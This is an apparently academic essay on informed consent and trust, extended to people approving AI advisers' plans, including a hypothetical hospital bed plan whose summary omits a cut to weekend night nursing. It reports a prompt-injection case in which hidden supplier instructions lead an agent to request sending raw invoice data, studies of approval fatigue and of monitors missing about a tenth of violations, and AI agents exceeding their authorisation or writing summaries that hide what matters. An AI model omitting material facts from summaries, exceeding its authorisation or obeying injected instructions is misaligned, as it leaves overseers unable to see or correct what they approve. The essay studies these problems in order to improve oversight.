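Montgomery sued and lost twice in the Scottish courts. Under *Sidaway*, a 1985 House of Lords decision, judges normally asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet, and expert witnesses said that they would have. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court found in her favour. Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, reasoned that doctors are experts on how large a risk is, but whether to run it is the patient's decision and may depend on things that have nothing to do with medicine. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows about any material risk of the recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives.

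A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, much as in *Canterbury v. Spence*. It is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to care about it, which covers patients with unusual concerns without expecting doctors to guess at them. A doctor may still withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, but not just because she might then make a choice the doctor thinks is wrong. English courts had already been moving away from *Sidaway* in practice, so the judgment partly confirmed an existing change.

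O'Neill would welcome the judges' statement that a doctor doesn't do her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. But the case shows how a patient can fail to get the further detail that O'Neill wants doctors to provide on request. McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk of shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about specific risks. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, her mother and sister were doctors, and she had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. If she didn't ask the right question, many other patients won't either, so the short account has to include the risks that are likely to matter to them.

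The case also shows that O'Neill's criteria need some interpretation. McLellan seems to have sincerely believed that her policy was good for mothers, and she followed it consistently. If trustworthiness required only good intentions, skill and consistency, she might have counted as trustworthy, and O'Neill's account would be open to the charge of paternalism. O'Neill can reply that leaving out a fact because it would change the patient's mind is dishonest, even if everything the doctor says is true. That seems right, but as in Anna Mohr's case, explaining why seems to require the idea that the decision was the patient's, so O'Neill's account avoids paternalism only by relying partly on that idea.

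The judges overcorrected when they suggested that patients no longer depend so heavily on their doctors for information, partly because they can use the internet. Montgomery gave birth before most people could easily look up medical information, but Paterson was still treating patients in 2011, and they could not have learned from any website what was in their biopsies.

### Trust and a say in decisions

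The judges also considered the objection that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear about everything that might go wrong. They answered that a doctor doesn't have to discuss the risks with a patient who says she doesn't want to. A patient can therefore still leave things to her doctor, as long as she is the one who chooses to.

Surveys suggest that many people want both trust and involvement. The Picker Institute's *Is the NHS becoming more patient-centred?* (2007) reported that most patients trusted health professionals and many wanted more involvement in decisions. *How patients' trust relates to their involvement in medical care* used a 1999 telephone survey of 553 American adults. It advises doctors not to assume that assertive patients distrust them, and concludes that promoting trust is unlikely to make the relationship paternalistic.

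In a much larger study, *What do patients value in their hospital care?*, Joffe, Manocchia and colleagues (2003) compared how strongly trust and involvement were related to patients' opinions of their hospitals. They surveyed adults who had left 51 Massachusetts hospitals in early 1998 and asked whether they would definitely recommend the hospital to family and friends. They then estimated how the odds of a yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of any other answer) varied with different parts of the patients' experience.

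| What patients reported | Odds ratio for recommending the hospital | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment with respect and dignity | 3.4 | 2.8–4.2 |
| Confidence and trust in providers | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Enough involvement in decisions | 1.4 | 1.1–1.6 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so involvement still mattered, but much less than trust or respect. Joffe and colleagues concluded that medical ethicists should pay more attention to trust and respect, and challenged what they called a narrow emphasis on autonomy and shared decisions.

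The results only partly support that conclusion. About 46% of the sample responded (12,680 of 27,414 people), and those who didn't may have felt differently. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show that trust caused the recommendations. Patients may also have counted being consulted as part of being treated with respect. Even if trust does make patients happier with their hospitals, it doesn't follow that doctors may leave them out of decisions.

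For O'Neill's purposes, the survey's larger problem is that it measured whether patients trusted their doctors and would recommend the hospital, not whether the doctors deserved that trust. Two of Paterson's private patients told the inquiry they had gone to him because friends recommended him.

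## Does the argument carry over to approving what an AI recommends?

A person who approves an AI adviser's plan may have only the adviser's account of what it contains, just as Ian Paterson's patients had only his account of their biopsy results.

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI adviser to reallocate beds and staff for the winter. The system produces a 140-page plan and a two-page summary. The manager reads the summary and approves the plan. He expects 20 beds to move from surgery to general medicine, waits in the emergency department to fall, and average nurse staffing to stay above the hospital's minimum on every ward. The summary is accurate on all three points. But the plan also cuts the number of nurses on weekend nights from four to three on the ward for frail elderly patients, as shown in a table on page 94. Extra weekday shifts make up the difference, so the ward's average hardly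 changes.

Managers already work in a similar way. Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. Directors use it for tasks such as summarising their papers.

### What the manager agreed to

O'Neill's premise that people consent to a proposal under a description holds for the manager too. He agreed to move 20 beds and to keep average staffing above the minimum, but not to have three nurses on weekend nights, because nothing he read implied it.

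The plan will also force the hospital to postpone some gallbladder operations, which the summary leaves out. The manager has less of an excuse here, because anyone who runs a hospital knows that operations get delayed when surgery loses 20 beds. He therefore accepted the delays even though nobody spelled them out. He knows more about hospitals than most patients know about surgery, so his approval covers more than a patient's consent would.

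Even a one-line approval request can leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is the right one and the file name looks ordinary. A user who clicks "approve" has agreed to send the file, but not the raw data, which he had expressly ruled out.

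If a human planner had left out the weekend rota because the manager would have objected, that would have been dishonest. It is much harder to say why an AI system left it out, but in both cases the manager's approval doesn't cover the rota.

### Where the manager is worse off than a patient

In the example, the AI system that wrote the plan also wrote the summary, and no human has read page 94. Surgeons also describe the operations they are going to perform, and human planners write their own summaries. But human planners would have spent weeks on this plan and argued about it with the ward's senior nurse. Several people would have known about the weekend rota, and any of them might have mentioned it.

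The manager could also assume a lot about a human planner. Most people know that frail patients fall at night, and a planner who trained as a nurse has professional duties and could lose their registration. None of this justifies any assumptions about the AI adviser, whose training may have rewarded whatever managers tend to approve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain how that could get worse over time. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. If developers count the approval as a success and train on it, they push the system towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers then have even less reason to stop and think. The paper warns of this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened. But it could arise without anyone intending it, as long as developers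 measure approval when they want good decisions.

The law deals with human agents partly by requiring disclosure. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the American rule that an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the person he acts for the material facts he knows. This rule is difficult to apply to an AI system because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

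Interviews with software developers suggest that reviewers often rely on the system's own account of its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. One checked finished work against the agent's explanations and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Another reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and released it. So reading all 140 pages might not have helped the manager much unless he knew what a safe rota looks like.

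Some consequences may be impossible for any reviewer to foresee. The effect of the bed plan depends on how thousands of admissions, discharges and shifts interact, and nobody could work that out by reading the plan. The same is true of reorganisations that people design, which hospitals often have to try out and correct. The problem is worse where, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, systems work at superhuman speed and scale and do things that nobody can undo. Asking a person to approve a plan whose consequences they can't foresee comes close to what O'Neill called an ethically bogus request.

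### How much do reviewers catch?

A patient usually consents to one operation at a time, but someone supervising an AI agent may face dozens of requests a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which it replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command.

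Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most requests with that check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the drop in refusals looks much more like fatigue than considered judgement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, likewise warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

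Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, three of which appear here:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
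| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 out of 30 whether they saw the log or the stated consequence. The manager's two-page summary corresponds to the short description in the top row, except that he also had the 140-page plan and didn't open it.

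Given results like these, a person's approval alone is not very reassuring. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without examining what the human achieves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems and intervene well, instead of noting that an approval button exists.

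One possible remedy is to ask people fewer, larger questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and proposes human decisions at defined points that depend on how risky and reversible the action is. Anthropic's figures give this some support, because the users who refused only 3% of single actions rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They were evidently reading the plans, although the figure doesn't show that they rejected the right ones. But the hospital manager faced one large question and still missed the weekend rota.

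### Where the manager is better off

A surgeon has other patients to see, but the manager can question an AI adviser all evening without tiring or offending it. He could ask which ward loses most under the plan, or ask for the best case against it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers already have agents test their plans for weaknesses, and that they compare several agents' suggestions because disagreements expose gaps. Agreement is less informative, because two systems that learned from much the same material may make the same mistake. The second then adds little, like O'Neill's extra copies of a newspaper. Still, one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues of having more confidence in a result when two agents gave similar answers.

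The hospital can also keep a record that doesn't depend on what the adviser reports about itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs what an agent does and traces which files it used to make others. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent's request broke the rules. The monitor is useful, but a reviewer who relied on it would not learn about the violations it missed, about a tenth of the total. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against such logs, and planting known errors to see whether the human reviewer notices them.

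The hospital could run identical copies of its AI adviser on a thousand invented plans, each with a dangerous rota somewhere in the middle, and count how many summaries mention the rota. If the system behaves the same way on real plans, a good result would give the manager evidence about its summaries that no patient has about her surgeon's explanations, since nobody can have the same surgeon perform the same operation a thousand times.

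The manager can also change his mind. O'Neill treats the power to withdraw consent as a check against coercion, and the manager has that power because he can restore the fourth nurse as soon as he learns about the rota. The check fails if the system acts before asking him. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying people, not giving them control.

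O'Neill's premise that the person who agrees can't check most of the description therefore applies less to the manager than to the patient. The manager could have found the weekend rota by asking one good question, but the patients on the ward depended on him to ask it.

### Authority instead of consent

A critic could object that the manager isn't consenting in the relevant sense. When the gallbladder patient consents, she releases the surgeon from a duty he owes her, whereas the manager is using the authority that comes with his job. People in authority routinely approve things they haven't read.

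The law of agency partly supports this objection. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, can authorise everything the agent does for him without hearing about each deal. By analogy, the manager could have told the adviser to manage the beds at its own discretion, and the weekend rota would then have been within its authority.

But the law requires more when the agent's loyalty is in question. General approval doesn't excuse self-dealing, such as an agent selling his own property to the principal. The principal has to agree to at least that type of transaction. He must also know all the material facts before he can ratify (accept afterwards) something the agent had no authority to do. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim from a traffic accident for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered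 the same sum from a fund run by the state bar. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but a Colorado court held that taking it did not clearly ratify the settlement.

The manager didn't authorize the adviser to act as it saw fit, and his hospital wanted him to judge this particular plan. If general approval had been enough, there would have been no reason to show him a summary. Doubts about an AI adviser's values also make his case more like those in which the law requires specifics, although an adviser whose loyalty is unknown differs somewhat from one with a known conflict of interest.

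Company law fits O'Neill's argument even better. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) quotes the Delaware statute that protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and others. According to a commentary on Mondaq, directors must reasonably believe these sources to be reliable and competent. AI isn't a "person" in the statute's sense, so directors can rely on it only through the people who use and validate it. Directors exercise authority, but the quality of their decision depends partly on whether their sources deserve trust.

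In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* reports that they relied solely on the chief executive's description of the deal, and that the Delaware Supreme Court held them personally liable for gross negligence. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* says this is the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of this kind, and that they probably would not do so again on the same facts.

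The objection is also right that an approval can be valid even when it rests on misleading information. If a surgeon misleads a patient, her consent fails and he may not operate, but the manager's approval may still bind the hospital even if a summary misled him. A nurse who follows the new rota does nothing wrong, and the manager has to answer for it. His authority makes the decision his, and people seem to want the same from a power of approval. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent that sent an email without asking them to confirm it. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task.

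But the manager's authority doesn't make the rota acceptable to the patients on the ward. The gallbladder patient may accept a risk to herself for a bad reason or for none, but the manager may not accept risks to other people that way, so even his fully informed approval justifies less than her consent does. He couldn't solve this by asking each patient, because the ward has one rota for everyone. O'Neill points out that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies for a similar reason, since water can't be purer for some households than for others. Someone who has considered how the rota affects people has to be able to defend it on its merits.

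Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that writing on human oversight focuses on the professional using the system and neglects the person subject to the decision. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that in some socially sensitive tasks, human judgement is part of the task itself, and endorsing a finished recommendation cannot replace it. Deciding which patients will have fewer nurses seems to be such a task. On that view, the manager failed to make a decision that was his to make, even if the rota turned out to be harmless.

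### Patients whose doctors use AI

AI also affects what patients themselves agree to. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* describes a hypothetical hospital that sets up a system to suggest care based partly on cost, and a doctor who accepts its suggestions uncritically. The patient still makes the final decision, but the system has already shaped her options. She depends on the description given by her doctor, who in turn depends on a system that other people configured.

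Writers disagree about how much to tell patients about the use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends disclosure in proportion to materiality, for instance when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or the choice of treatment. It notes that European Union law has required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and that Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* calls for the broader Italian rule to apply everywhere, and warns that earlier explanations may become outdated if a system keeps learning.

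Others think this asks too much of patients. In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates wanted patients to be notified, while physicians worried about overwhelming them. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Many participants in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* didn't think patients should be able to choose whether doctors used AI.

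Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* disagreed about whether they wanted to know if their physician used AI. One said he didn't ask plumbers about their tools and trusted his physician in the same way. Another wanted to know so that he could tell that AI had influenced the physician's opinion. The comparison with plumbing works only if the physician can judge when the tool is wrong.

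People can give consent without being told how the system works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites the argument that informed consent has only ever required an understanding of risks and benefits. That seems right, since few patients know how an anaesthetic works. But someone has to have measured the risks honestly, so consent still depends on a trustworthy background.

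The most practical proposal resembles O'Neill's layers of information. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes telling the patient one sentence about the AI and giving her a 30-second plain-language label with a link to more information. She could also choose a review by humans alone, without penalty. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* raised a problem with such choices: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" The hospital can provide a human-only review only if it has clinicians free to do it.

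The proposed opening sentence also assures the patient that a human remains responsible for her care. If her doctor approves the AI's recommendations the way the manager approved the bed plan, the doctor will still answer for a mistake, but the assurance may mislead the patient about who made the decision.

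## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

If a doctor approves whatever an AI system recommends, the patient depends on the system at least as much as on the doctor. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2020) argues that the patient can rely on such a system but can't trust it. He thinks trust requires something beyond reliance that no AI system can supply, so whether he is right depends on what else trust requires.

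### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, thought that to trust someone is to rely on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he wasn't keeping his hours for their sake. Shoppers can rely on a grocer's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoned food, but they trust him only if they also think he wants them not to be harmed.

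Karen Jones added that the trusted person should respond to being trusted. In a 1996 definition that Hatherley quotes, trusting someone partly means expecting her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". If the gallbladder patient trusts a friend to drive her home from hospital, she expects him to turn up partly because she is counting on him. In the later *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones no longer treats good will as a separate ingredient. A trustworthy person is competent in the matter at hand and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. She may do so out of friendship or because she is a conscientious doctor. Fear doesn't qualify, because a frightened employee who meets his boss's expectations is responding to the prospect of punishment and would stop if the threat were removed.

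Russell Hardin bases trust more on self-interest. He thought I trust you when I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Jones objects that, on this account, people are trustworthy only while it benefits them. She uses Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

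Hardin said he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, although he might rely on it heavily.

Other philosophers explain trust in terms of obligations instead of motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes an example from Katherine Hawley, in which a man regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats what is left. She relies on him, but she can't complain if he brings less one day, because he never committed to feeding her. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen 2012) describes a family of theories on which trusting someone includes holding them responsible for doing what one trusts them to do. On these theories, the truster must think that the person ought to do it, not just predict that they will.

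### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley argues that AI systems fail on both counts. They have no motives, so they can't have good will towards a patient or make her interests their own. They can't bear obligations either. If a system missed a patient's cancer and she died, it would make no sense to blame the system, and people would instead blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise. He therefore thinks that the European Union's experts on "trustworthy AI" should have aimed for reliable AI instead. *Keep Trusting* quotes one of those experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, calling the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

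Hatherley also worries that AI could damage the relationship between patients and doctors. A stethoscope doesn't threaten a patient's trust in her doctor, because the doctor interprets the sounds. But if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. The patient will then depend on the judgement of something she can't trust, and her relationship with her doctor will lose some of its value. She may also become less willing to reveal sensitive information or follow advice, since research links both to trust.

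However, doctors already defer to pathologists their patients never meet, and the patients still trust their doctors. Hatherley could reply that a pathologist is a person, whom someone can trust and blame. But a doctor who defers to software on the diagnosis may still notice that her patient is frightened and find out what the patient cares about. Ms D's doctor would have to consider her hope of conceiving even if a computer could estimate the odds very well. Hatherley's fear seems most justified when doctors stop using their own judgement altogether and approve recommendations the way the hospital manager approved the bed plan.

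### Do AI systems have motives?

When Hatherley wrote, medical AI mostly meant systems that detected eye disease in photographs or predicted which patients would return to hospital. Such a system turns an image or a record into a score, so there is little point in asking what it is trying to achieve. But a conversational AI adviser today, if asked to free hospital beds for the winter, can divide the task into steps, notice that one has failed and try another. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call this ability to pursue a user's goal through a series of actions the user has not specified "agency", though they doubt that it involves intentions.

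If a motive is just an aim that guides behaviour across different situations, the premise that AI has no motivation at all is false. But Hatherley's conclusion requires only the narrower premise that AI has no good will. A chess program aims at checkmate without wishing anyone well. An AI adviser that aims to help its user comes closer to having good will, because its aim at least concerns her.

Whether that could ever amount to goodwill depends partly on whether goodwill has to include feeling. Baier's Tanner Lectures of 1991 describe a trustworthy person as someone who feels some concern for those who trust her, especially when things go wrong. Nobody has shown that an AI adviser feels concern for anyone. Its kind words aren't good evidence of concern, since a system that learned from human writing would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. *On the Need to Rethink Trust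 in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports the philosophical objection that current AI is not conscious and so cannot betray anyone.

Jones's account may require less. She wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she interpreted having a will broadly enough to include companies and government bodies. Few people think that a company feels anything. Her later account focuses on which considerations move an agent, and her treatment of fear suggests a way to test this by removing the threat and seeing whether the agent still does what it was relied on to do. The same test could distinguish a medical adviser that recommends the best treatment from one that resembles the frightened employee and recommends whatever the doctor will approve.

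Passing such a test would not settle the matter for Jones, who thinks trustworthiness depends on being able to recognise that other people have made plans based on what they expect one to do, and to treat this as a reason. AI advisers can describe in detail how a user relies on them, but it is much less clear whether these descriptions affect their behaviour in the way that reasons affect a person's deliberation.

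*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the Trust Game, in which one player hands money to another, the amount grows, and the second player decides how much to give back. The paper measures how much language models give back, and whether the description of the first player affects this. The results are better evidence of behaviour than of motives. A model might return a fair share because it responds to the other player's dependence, or because people in the texts it learned from usually return one.

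Modern AI systems also differ from Hardin's automaton because nobody fully programmed them. Manzini and colleagues point out that such systems can act in ways that depart from their users' goals and even from their developers' intentions. This weakens the complaint that a machine merely carries out somebody else's instructions, and it makes a trained system more like something a person might trust. But it can also make the system harder to rely on, since Hardin could rely heavily on his automaton precisely because someone had programmed it to serve his interests.

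### Trusting people through a machine

Hatherley's point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether AI has motives, because even a system with admirable aims can't lose a licence or pay compensation with its own money. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) accepts that a system can't have obligations but argues that doctors can trust it anyway.

On Nickel's account, to trust something is to give it discretion over a question that matters, because one expects it to answer well and thinks that it should. Suppose a doctor used to judge for herself which frail patients needed extra help to stay out of hospital, but now largely follows a colour-coded risk score produced by software. She has given the software part of her professional discretion. She thinks it ought to answer correctly because that is what it is for, just as a kettle ought to boil water. Nickel calls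 the software "the object, but not the bearer" of a moral obligation. The people who design and deploy it owe that obligation to the doctor because they invited her to rely on their product.

The doctor will probably never meet the designers, but Nickel thinks she can still trust them through their software. Similarly, someone quarantined at home may come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without ever seeing them or knowing whether it is one person or several.

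Nickel rejects the "simple" trust that Andrea Ferrario and his colleagues proposed in reply to Hatherley. On their view, a doctor trusts a system once she has seen enough of its performance to use it without continuing to check. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly holds that people can trust AI in the sense that they stop questioning whether it works, even though AI lacks the motives that other forms of trust require. Both views describe a real attitude, but a doctor can have the same attitude toward a ventilator. Nickel objects that under simple trust, the doctor can blame only herself if the system fails, whereas his account explains why she could also blame the people who sold it to her.

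He proposes four tests of whether such trust is sound. Which question has the doctor handed over? Are there good reasons for handing it over, such as greater accuracy or more consistent decisions? Does she have access to those reasons? Are there proper limits on the system's authority? A doctor's trust would fail the third test if, without her knowledge, managers were using the same software to compare her performance with her colleagues'. The hospital manager's trust fails the first, because he didn't realise he was letting his adviser decide how many nurses would work on weekend nights.

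Nickel's account works best for tools with a single purpose. The designers of a risk score choose what it predicts and which data it uses, so they can reasonably be said to exercise discretion through it. But nobody at the company that built the manager's adviser thought about that ward, and the weekend rota might have surprised them as much as it surprised him, so they hardly exercised discretion over it. They may still owe him a duty of care, as a drug company does to patients whose individual reactions it can't foresee. If the manager trusts them, he has reason to believe that they tested the adviser carefully, but much less reason to believe that this particular plan is good.

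The same difficulty affects function-based accounts more generally. In Mitja Kara's summary, the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethical limits. If people ask a system about anything from nurse staffing to divorce, its intended function is little more than giving good advice, and users often need help judging what counts as good advice.

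### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues replace motives with alignment, meaning a match with users' values and interests. They argue that users are justified in trusting an AI assistant if they have good evidence that it can do what it is supposed to do and that it is aligned with them. Building such an assistant requires a developer with the necessary skill and with motives and commitments that favour users.

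Either the assistant or its developer can fail without the other failing. A company might want its medical assistant to give safe advice but train it on an internet forum where people without medical knowledge discuss their illnesses. The assistant would then give persuasive but dangerous advice. Another company might build a travel assistant that works as intended, by favouring hotels that have paid for access to customers. Its users may think of it as a friend who knows their tastes. All six researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which develop AI assistants, but they acknowledge that users often can't tell what a system optimises for or which safety checks it has passed.

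Manzini and colleagues agree with Hatherley that AI lacks the motives and commitments needed for real betrayal. They still use the word "trust", partly because trust involves uncertainty and AI systems are complex and unpredictable. That is a weak reason, since the weather is uncertain too and nobody trusts it in Baier's sense. Their account is more useful as a description of well-founded reliance on something that has aims.

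It also concerns only the user's trust. An adviser could be perfectly aligned with a manager who cares mostly about waiting times, and serve him well by taking a nurse away from frail patients at weekends. The manager would have good grounds to rely on the adviser, but the patients wouldn't.

Some critics think even alignment leaves out what matters most. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, argues that trust is a moral relationship with responsibilities on both sides, so trust in healthcare requires moral responsiveness as well as accuracy and transparency. This is what Ms D wants from her doctor. But if an AI system can't bear responsibilities, the doctor or the hospital would have to provide the relationship, so the argument supports Hatherley's case for keeping doctors involved more than it supports trusting the system.

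Other writers defend trust in the system itself. *Intentional machines* defends trusting medical AI against the charges that it is confused and that it is dangerous. Mainz argues against Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. This is enough to refute Hatherley's claim that no familiar account allows it, but a patient might reasonably ask whether that account describes the kind of trust she wants.

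### What depends on the answer

Saying "trust" rather than "rely on" can affect whom people hold responsible. Nickel discusses Mark Ryan's argument that talk of trusting AI treats it as a responsible agent and lets its developers escape responsibility. Nickel replies that confusion about responsibility more probably comes from the number of people involved in making and running these systems. Both could be partly true. For example, a hospital that tells patients "our AI let you down" uses the language of betrayal to avoid saying who failed to test the system.

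Loose use of the word "trust" also makes measurements less reliable. Baltes and colleagues found that research on software development rarely defines trust and often equates it with how readily developers accept AI-generated code. But many developers use these tools while distrusting their accuracy, so acceptance is poor evidence of trust. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, observe that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a system's real qualities and for users' impressions of them. A system's developer can improve those impressions without improving the system. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents can appear confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they have demonstrated competence.

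The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to follow an adviser's recommendation. The computer scientist Jade Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, worries that marketing will weaken the word "trust", as it has weakened "love" by applying it to ovens. But her practical question is how her grandmother could know that an AI system has done what it was supposed to do and nothing else. Her grandmother needs an answer whether philosophers call her attitude trust or reliance. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* takes a similar approach to medical AI, setting aside the definition of trust to classify the ways people get trust wrong.

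Reliance can require more than a good track record, though. Nickel and Vaesen give the example of someone hiring a company to dredge a harbour. The client can estimate the risks directly, or ask whether the company is competent and has reason to do the work properly. The second approach helps when the client can't put numbers on the risks. The first approach often works for a hospital's risk score. Staff can compare the score's predictions with what happened to thousands of discharged patients, and as long as new patients resemble the old ones, staff don't need to ask about motives.

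People also want advice about situations with few precedents, such as a new disease or an extreme staff shortage, where an adviser's past success may show little about what it will do next. With human advisers, knowing their motives helps. A patient who knows that her doctor cares about her can roughly predict how he will treat her in circumstances neither of them has imagined. Baier says that to trust someone is to let her decide how best to advance one's welfare, and to give her the benefit of the doubt when she does something surprising. She contrasts this with a mother who springs to her child's defence as dependably as "a well-programmed robot".

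If Hatherley is right, an AI adviser has no good will from which its user could predict what it will do. She still has to predict that, and calling her attitude "reliance" doesn't make it easier. She needs some other reason to expect the adviser to serve her interests in cases nobody has tested. Nickel and Vaesen also argue that higher stakes make trust harder to justify, and the same is surely true of reliance. O'Neill's tests of honesty, competence and reliability don't mention good will, but reliability in familiar cases won't be enough to justify relying on the adviser in untested ones.

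Good aims alone would not make an AI adviser trustworthy. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because nobody authorised him to paint. *Assistant or Actor?* makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which may produce excellent work without respecting the limits of what their users have authorised. The user therefore needs evidence about what the adviser does when her interests differ from what she would approve of, and when it could achieve more by exceeding its instructions.

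## What can testing show about an AI adviser's values?

Developers can look for such evidence by creating these situations on purpose. A tester might give the adviser a task that it could finish faster by exceeding its instructions, or ask for a plan that would please the hospital manager and harm his patients. If the adviser behaves well in 1,000 such trials, how much this should reassure the manager depends on how an adviser with bad values would have behaved in them.

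### A thousand clean trials

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of 1,000 clean trials if the adviser has bad values, divided by the probability of the same result if it has good ones.

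Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser has bad values. He assumes that a good adviser never lapses and that a bad one has a 1% chance of lapsing in each trial, whatever happens in the others. A good adviser is then certain to pass all 1,000 trials, while a bad one passes them all with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. After the adviser passes every trial, the odds that it has bad values fall from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.000043, or about 0.000005. The manager should now think the chance of bad values is about 5 in a million.

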